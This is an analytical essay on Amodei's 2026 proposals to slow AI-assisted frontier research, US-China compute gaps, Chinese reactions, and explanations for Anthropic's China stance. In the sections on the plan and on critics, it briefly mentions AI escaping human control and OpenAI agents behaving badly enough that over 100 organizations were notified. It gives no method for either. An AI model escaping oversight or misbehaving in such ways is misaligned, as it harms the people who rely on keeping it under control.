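In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea of coordination among American labs into an outline for legislation. One of its principles is a speed limit, under which a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

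A three-month American lead would be gone after one 90-day wait if every American lab waited, no Chinese lab did, and the next American models came out a full 90 days late. The delay would probably be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. But the rule would apply to each big improvement, so the Americans could keep following it and stay ahead only if the Chinese labs fell further behind between waits.

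Amodei dealt with China fairly briefly this time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly summarizes his argument that America has other ways to slow China, has to weigh the danger from China against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed a chip security bill in Congress, along with two bills he had endorsed in June, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

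Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps reduce America's lead only slightly as long as other American labs carry on, but Anthropic could lose some ground to OpenAI. In October it had told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI, and the 14-day wait delays that work. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to want a law that applies to everyone.

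Amodei also revised his account of the race to the top. In 2023 he had said it did not matter who ended up ahead. He now wrote that the race works better when the responsible company leads, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. As an example, he said that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

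This may well influence OpenAI and Google, which want to hire the same people. It is much less likely to influence DeepSeek, and Amodei relies instead on export controls and diplomacy for China.

### Nine times as many chips

Amodei measures the lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this is the wrong measure. He thinks America's real advantage is its compute, which he puts at about nine times China's, a lead he considers worth several years. Epoch AI's figures suggest about seven times, which would not change the argument much.

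Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs devote to it, while continuing to use AI. He assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it.

Parrack doubts that pacing would delay the labs much. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and had notified more than 100 organizations about the behavior of its agents. Careful work might prevent some of these setbacks. Labs could also use the time to protect themselves against spies. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight by stealing or distilling American models.

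Parrack's case centers on how much extra chips speed up AI research. AI does a growing share of that research, so a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Doubling the chips less than doubles the speed, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. An American lab could then use twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, still work about 1.4 times as fast, and have over 40 percent of its chips left for safety and security.

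Parrack argues that even if faster research gave America no advantage and the two countries' models were equally good, America could run nine times as many copies. It could set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still have more AI workers than China everywhere else. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If three American labs each matched China's research effort separately, America would still have about 15 times as much left.

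If Parrack is right, Amodei's rule is too strict. America could let its lead in months shrink to nothing and still be the stronger power, so it could slow down for longer than the rule allows. Amodei's June essay suggests otherwise, since its medieval swordsmen would lose to modern marines even if there were nine times as many swordsmen. But the swordsmen stand for AI that is three years behind, and Parrack is describing models of about the same quality.

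The 1.9 estimate also implies that a Chinese lab, working at about half the American speed, would fall nearly six months further behind each year. But by public measures, Chinese labs kept up in 2026. The American advantage may be too new to show, since it depends on AI that can do research. Chinese labs may also have stayed close by copying American models. If so, security and the limits on distillation would matter more to the plan, because extra compute does not preserve a lead in models that others can copy.

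One of three objections Parrack himself considers is that China might pool its compute while America could not. This is serious because, on Epoch AI's figures, a single Chinese project with every chip in the country at the end of 2025 would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. Taking those chips from every other use would be a major sacrifice for Beijing, but American labs might need permission to work together in response.

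He also asks what would happen if export controls failed while America was slowing down. The nine-to-one ratio depends partly on those controls, so their failure could remove the advantage that makes pacing feasible. His remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident, for example by misjudging how far along a Chinese lab was. The compute argument helps most with this objection, because a country with far more chips could speed up again, and spies who copied its models would still not have its chips.

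### Beijing's response

Amodei published the essay twelve days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet to discuss AI and other matters. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the world's efforts to govern AI.

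An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. In June The Decoder, which has no tie to Beijing, had described Amodei's previous essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry had called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". That is probably a mistake, because Global Times describes the ministry as responding, days before Amodei published, to American accusations about distillation.

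Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports three Chinese experts' criticisms of Amodei. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a slowdown would need China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary technology company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation.

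A state newspaper chose these experts, but Xiang's objection is a good one. Amodei can reply that the controls come first, to give America time until an agreement is possible. The Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Western countries restricted its access to technology, so a government can negotiate with others that are trying to hold it back. But by then its nuclear forces were roughly equal to America's. A freeze on AI in 2026 would have left China in second place, and Beijing would have wanted something in return for accepting that.

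In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questioned how America could seek China's cooperation on safety while denying it compute. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she asked. She thought each country mainly wanted to keep the other from gaining a chokehold over its technology.

Some Chinese engineers distrust Anthropic in particular. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote the day after the essay came out. Liu was sad that AI would soon match his skill at writing low-level code for chips. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same models and end his career even if he stopped. He also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Amodei reasons about China much as Liu reasons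 about other companies. Both think their own restraint would achieve little while others carry on, and both distrust the people they expect to get ahead.

### The danger of falling behind

Some Americans thought the plan did too much for China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump, who had answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei designed his rule to meet this objection, since American labs would never slow down enough to fall behind. But the rule cannot satisfy someone who wants America to be as far ahead as possible, because each month that labs spend on safety shortens their lead by a month.

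Bauschard criticized the plan from the other side. He accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. A country could lead in test scores, hacking, robotics, factories or the everyday use of AI, and the same country might not lead in all of them. He suggests asking whether an advantage is large enough to defeat the other side's defenses and whether it will outlast the next model. A Chinese ability to disable American weapons would pass that test, but a Chinese model that topped a ranking for a month would not.

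Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that China's AI will obey the state that owns it. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that Chinese projects lose control of their AI and the possibility that they keep control and use it to dominate others. But Amodei does assume, without much evidence, that America would handle the risk of losing control better.

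Shultz disputes that assumption. He says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and he rejects the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" it. Amodei's own essay supports Shultz on the second point, because it relies heavily on an accident at OpenAI and mentions others at Anthropic. On the first point, Anthropic had shown in May that few Chinese labs published safety tests, which suggests that they are less careful but is weak evidence of what they fear. ABC News reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

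### A slowdown led by the leader

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two straight quarters, was beating OpenAI and was about to go public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, and the large AI companies requested an exemption from it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a ruse.

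A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Companies that can legally agree on how fast to improve their products might also find it easier to agree on other things, such as prices. Both are good reasons for the government to set the limits and watch how companies carry them out.

They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives. Its lead was less secure than Karpf thought, because that same month developers on OpenRouter began spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. Altman, Musk and Hassabis also supported the plan, and they would not all benefit from keeping Anthropic in front. In November Amodei asked for binding law, which partly answers Karpf, and delayed Anthropic's training by six weeks, less than two weeks after the company went public. The delay was a modest sacrifice, but Anthropic made it without any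 promise that its competitors would do the same.

The measures against China are easier to explain as self-interest. If American labs slowed down and Chinese labs did not, Anthropic would lose customers to Chinese models. The chip controls that protect America's lead would also protect Anthropic's sales.

### What Amodei would accept from Beijing

Both essays accept, at least in principle, that there should be agreements with China. In September Amodei wrote that pacing AI across the world "will require cooperation with China". In November he again asked the United States to seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for taking steps during Xi's visit toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

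In a CBS interview that Shultz describes, Amodei said he had "a hawkish position on China" but thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, in the November essay, he had called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. A freeze that China followed would remove that reason, so the two statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is unlikely.

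He had been more doubtful before. In February 2025 he guessed that agreements with Beijing might make things 10 percent safer, and in January 2026 he saw no way to enforce an agreement to stop. The Decoder noted that his June essay treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. By September, his three-step plan included coordination with authoritarian governments, although he still added "to the extent this is possible".

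He gave it a higher priority but was not much more confident that it would work. In 2025 he had also said that compelling evidence of a danger to everyone might change Beijing's attitude, and by September 2026 he believed the Hugging Face incident showed such a danger. Smith (2026) likewise argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has to become properly afraid of AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thought important groups might not take up pacing until the American or Chinese government made it a priority, and it wanted the September talks to send a serious signal.

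Amodei's choice of words may make this harder. A freelance policy adviser argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The adviser cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but admits that the study did not cover political leaders. Governments often negotiate with others that insult them, so I expect the chip controls to matter more to Beijing than Amodei's wording.

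Checking compliance is a larger obstacle. Amodei says that outside evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If governments made such a promise, China would presumably have to let foreigners examine its labs, and America would have to let Chinese inspectors, or inspectors whom Beijing trusts, into companies such as Anthropic. Chip controls make this harder, as Ding had warned in May. Amodei wants both the controls and a verifiable agreement, but the better the controls work, the sooner Chinese labs may be training on chips that no American can inspect.

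## Five explanations for the change

Anthropic's leaders spoke of unnamed "adversaries" in 2023, of China in January 2025, and repeatedly of the CCP by December 2025. The public record shows the dates, wording and requests but not the motives, and no former employee seems to have described publicly how the company came to make China a theme. Jeffrey Ding writes in ChinAI that many of the people best placed to criticize Anthropic's geopolitics, including several former Biden officials, now work there or hope to.

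Outsiders have to infer Anthropic's motives, and five explanations are worth testing. Chinese labs may have become stronger. Amodei may have held the view for years before expressing it. Anthropic may want protection from cheap competitors. It may have adapted to a new government in Washington. It may also need a reason to build a technology it calls dangerous. More than one of these can be true, so this section examines which dates and actions each can explain.

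### What Anthropic asked for, and from whom

| Date | Document | Audience | Rival named | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senate testimony | Congress | Unnamed "adversaries" | Safety tests, a secure chip supply chain |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Public | An "authoritarian bloc" | A coalition of democracies with a clear lead |
| 6 January 2025 | Op-ed with Pottinger | Incoming administration | China | Conditions on chip sales to third countries |
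| 29 January 2025 | Essay on DeepSeek | Public | China | Well-enforced export controls |
| March 2025 | AI Action Plan submission | White House | "Adversaries", China | A ban on H20 sales, checks on smuggling |
| April 2025 | Comment on the Diffusion Rule | Commerce Department | China | Keep and adjust the rule |
| July 2025 | Memo on Gulf money | Staff | Other AI companies | Accept the investment |
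| September 2025 | Ownership rule | Customers | China | None (ends sales to Chinese-owned companies) |
| December 2025 | Chhabra's testimony | Congress | CCP | Controls on chips, tools and remote access |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Public | CCP, first of four groups | No chips for the CCP, limits on democracies |
| February 2026 | Memo on the Pentagon | Staff | OpenAI | None |
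| May 2026 | *2028* | Washington | CCP | Chip controls, action on distillation |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Public, Congress | Repressive regimes | Compulsory tests, a coalition of democracies |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | AI industry, Washington | CCP | A slowdown within America's lead |
| October 2026 | Registration statement | Investors | Competing companies | Buy shares |
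| November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | AI industry, Congress | China | A speed limit, with export controls kept |

The rival named varies much more from row to row than the policy requested. Anthropic asks for control over chips in nearly every document written for the government or the public, starting with the 2023 testimony. Since this central policy predates the change, an explanation mainly has to account for why Anthropic began to name China, said more about it and proposed a growing list of measures.

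### Amodei's own account

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he wrote the DeepSeek essay because people who had only just started paying attention to AI were misreading R1, and he saw "a lot of things that were just not correct". This explains the essay but not the op-ed, which named China two weeks before R1 came out.

He also said in that interview that he had long been concerned about China and had only recently begun talking about it. In the spring of 2025, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that he had supported export controls "for several years, even before DeepSeek came out". "Several" overstates it, because the American controls on AI chips were then about two and a half years old. But he had asked the Senate in July 2023 to guard the chip supply chain, which supports the rest of his claim.

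At the same event, he said that he and his future co-founders had realized in 2019 and 2020 that larger models would probably have "very serious national security implications". He said they left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking seriously the need to build the technology well, and he didn't give national security as a reason.

### Stronger Chinese labs

Anthropic began to talk about China before Chinese labs caught up, which is too early for their progress to have caused the change. *Machines of Loving Grace* came out three months before R1, and the op-ed also came out before R1. Amodei may have known more than the public about DeepSeek by then, but in the op-ed he argued that export controls had slowed China down. That would be an odd argument to make if he was alarmed that a Chinese lab was catching up.

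The explanation fits events after January 2025 better. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that until recently only three to five companies could build frontier models, all of them American, and that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with them. "That actually worries me," he said. Anthropic's submission on the AI Action Plan followed within weeks, although the company would presumably have sent something anyway, since the White House had invited comments from everyone. In 2026, Kimi K3 came out two months before Amodei warned that Chinese projects might pull ahead.

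But Anthropic's advice hardly depended on how well China was doing, since Amodei treated both China's difficulties and DeepSeek's success as reasons for export controls. Chinese progress probably made him speak more often and more urgently, but it doesn't explain well why he wanted the controls.

### An old view, newly expressed

The best evidence that Amodei had long thought this way is his 2023 testimony, in which he already asked for controls on chips and made the argument about adversaries. He gave it before R1, before the 2024 election and before any Chinese model competed seriously with Claude, so he had no fresh reason to voice these ideas.

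Anthropic adopted its responsible scaling policy in 2023, promising stricter precautions as its models became more dangerous. Amodei later told ChinaTalk that the policy's two highest levels require security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model, and that the company had thought a lot about US-China competition when it wrote them. In June 2025, TechCrunch's *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust* quoted him as having "long believed" that democracies must keep the lead. The testimony is stronger evidence than either statement because he gave it at the time, whereas these describe his earlier thinking after the fact and he had nothing to lose by making them.

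At least one of Amodei's positions changed, so the claim that only the expression was new still goes too far. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that American companies could let Chinese customers use powerful models for drug development or energy production while blocking military uses. He called this "a useful form of trade" and said it should happen. Seven months later, Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned companies everywhere, whatever they used Claude for. In December Chhabra asked the Senate to stop companies headquartered in China from using frontier American models remotely, with no exception for drug development.

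A long-held view also doesn't explain why Amodei named China as a rival in January 2025 and not earlier. He could have done so in July 2023, when senators repeatedly asked him about China, or in his 15,000-word essay of October 2024.

### Commercial interest

A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would push for measures that hurt its competitors but barely hurt its own business, and it would push harder as those competitors took its customers. Global Times explains Amodei's proposals this way, and so do some American critics. Anthropic's accusations about distillation fit this explanation well, because it made them in 2026, when Chinese labs were selling cheap models that did well at coding, one of Claude's main uses.

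The earlier dates don't fit this explanation well. Chinese models were no threat to Anthropic's sales when Amodei testified in 2023, and not much of a threat in October 2024. By February 2025 he saw the possibility, and told ChinaTalk that there would be competition if a Chinese company learned to run its models very cheaply. But by then he had been asking for chip controls for a year and a half.

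Anthropic also gave up revenue for its position by refusing Chinese-owned customers. If the rule cost $300 million, that is about a hundred times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025, so it would have been a very expensive way to win favor in Washington. The company was growing fast enough to afford the loss, but commercial interest alone does not obviously explain why it refused customers that no competitor was turning away.

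The quarrel with Nvidia is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks. Anthropic had other chip suppliers, since Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was using Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. This made a public fight with the leading designer of AI chips less risky. Nvidia still agreed to invest in Anthropic seven months later.

Ding raises a different commercial objection. He doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is the right one to complain about copying. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic complained.

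### Adapting to Washington

Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. If Anthropic was adapting to the new administration, we would expect its language to have changed soon afterwards. We would also expect Anthropic to have hired people the administration trusted and to have avoided fights with the administration.

The op-ed fits this explanation closely. In it, Amodei first named China as the likely rival, two months after the election and two weeks before the inauguration. The headline included Trump's name, and one of his former officials co-wrote the piece. But Amodei had published the entente plan in October, before anyone knew who would win, so the new administration can explain why he named China but not why he proposed the plan.

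Anthropic's lobbying spending began to rise before the 2024 election and rose steeply after it. According to Axios (2024), Anthropic spent $150,000 in the second quarter of 2024 and $220,000 in the third, which ended five weeks before the vote. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $910,000 in the second (Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending*, 2025). Its total for 2025 was $3.1 million, more than four times the 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. In the first half of 2026 alone, it spent over $3.5 million (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

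Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) compares lobbying spending in the first five quarters of Trump's term with the five before them. Anthropic's spending rose 494 percent and OpenAI's 98.5 percent. The advocacy group's comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which registered its first in-house lobbyist in March 2024, more than five months into the earlier period. Anthropic was also growing very fast, and the whole industry was spending more on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

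Companies do not have to divide their lobbying totals by subject, so how much Anthropic spent on China is unknown. In Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024), the only specific issue is "Artificial intelligence policy". A year later the company reported lobbying on export controls and competition with China, but also on the AI provisions of Trump's budget bill, which at one point would have blocked state AI laws, a measure Anthropic opposed. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025), for the third quarter, lists chip exports, data center permits, AI education and an executive order against "woke AI". By early 2026, the company was also lobbying on distillation and on the Pentagon's supply chain designation (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the increase in spending therefore went toward disputes with the administration.

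The hires are harder to explain as an attempt to please Trump. Chhabra had worked in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2025 and led its policy on export controls (Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*). He was one of several former Biden staffers who joined early in 2025, and The Information reported that these hires aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. That June, the company nearly hired a Republican to head government relations, but called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

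Anthropic continued to hire people who had worked for Democrats. The three new lobbyists it reported in the first quarter of 2026 included Biden's former liaison to the Senate and a longtime aide to House Democrats. In August, Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* notes that he co-led a study that helped California pass an AI safety law, the kind of state law that many Republicans wanted to prevent.

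Anthropic did court Republicans, mostly through outside lobbying firms. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republicans, and about $250,000 to one aligned with Democrats. One of Anthropic's own lobbyists, Mary Croghan, had been a senior Republican aide on the Judiciary Committee. The company also set up a council of national security advisers that included officials from the first Trump administration and the Biden administration (Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*).

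David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". He had a point about chips, since Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials wrote and Trump's officials dropped, and opposed the H200 sales that Trump approved. Its chip policy therefore doesn't look like an attempt to adapt to Trump's government.

Anthropic seems to have changed how it presented its policy to Washington much more than the policy itself. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies should put America's national security first. He praised the first Trump administration's restrictions on Chinese chipmakers and compared weaker chip controls to the Clinton administration's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization, a comparison likely to appeal to Republicans. After Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025,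 Amodei published a statement that stressed the company's cooperation with the administration and cited the revenue it had given up over China.

The hires may still have changed what the company asked for. Chhabra cannot have shaped the October 2024 essay as an employee, because he was still in the White House. But after he joined, Anthropic's requests became longer and more technical, especially on chipmaking tools, and he named the CCP far more often in his testimony than the company had in anything it had published before. People who had spent four years writing export controls would probably make detailed technical requests and name the CCP often.

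### A reason to keep building

Anthropic says that AI could be catastrophic, which raises the question of why it builds AI. One answer is that an autocracy will otherwise build it first. If Anthropic talks about China because it needs that answer, the argument should appear wherever the company defends its own work, and the company should rely on it more as pressure to stop building AI grows.

The argument did become more prominent. *Core views on AI safety* did not include it in March 2023, and Amodei gave it one sentence in his testimony that July. By January 2026 it was one of his two main reasons for thinking nobody could stop AI, and by that autumn he was using it to set a limit on how far American labs should slow down.

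Ding thinks the urgency is partly a technique. In his view, Anthropic doesn't quite manufacture an emergency but will "strategically deploy one for its own purposes", and he compares this to Christians who justify wars by saying that the end times are near. This describes how the argument works on an audience, but it doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves the argument, since he could find it convenient and still sincerely believe it.

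Two things count against this explanation. First, Anthropic has never needed China to justify its work, because "other companies will build it anyway" justifies it just as well. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek explains his own work that way in the post that Zhang translates. Second, Amodei did not use China as a justification in the quoted parts of the Gulf memo, although he was writing to the employees who would most want one.

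The other difficulty is that Anthropic has been trying to get rid of the excuse. A lab that needed China as a reason to hurry would be better off with Chinese competitors close behind. Anthropic has asked for a lead of one to two years, and Amodei says America should use part of its lead to work on safety. If the controls produced that lead, "China will overtake us" would be a much weaker answer to anyone who asked the company to slow down. A cynic could reply that they have not, so Anthropic can still use the excuse.

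### Acts that fit several explanations

Much of the record fits more than one of these explanations. The January 2025 op-ed is consistent with an old conviction, voiced when a new government was about to set chip policy, and also with a company's attempt to win that government's favor. Hiring Chhabra would make sense for a lab that believed in export controls and wanted an expert, or for one that wanted influence in Congress. Tighter chip controls would hold back both the Chinese army and Moonshot's next model. Limiting a slowdown to the length of America's lead protects democracies, if Amodei is right about the danger, and it also protects Anthropic's sales and its reason for continuing.

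Acts that fit fewer explanations are more informative. The 2023 testimony came too early for DeepSeek, Trump or cheap Chinese models to have prompted it, which leaves an old conviction or the need for a justification. Anthropic's opposition to the H200 sales is hard to explain as flattery of the president, because he approved them. The Gulf investments are the hardest to explain by principle alone, because a company moved only by its dislike of autocracies would have refused Abu Dhabi's money. A wish to keep up with OpenAI would have been a good reason to take it.
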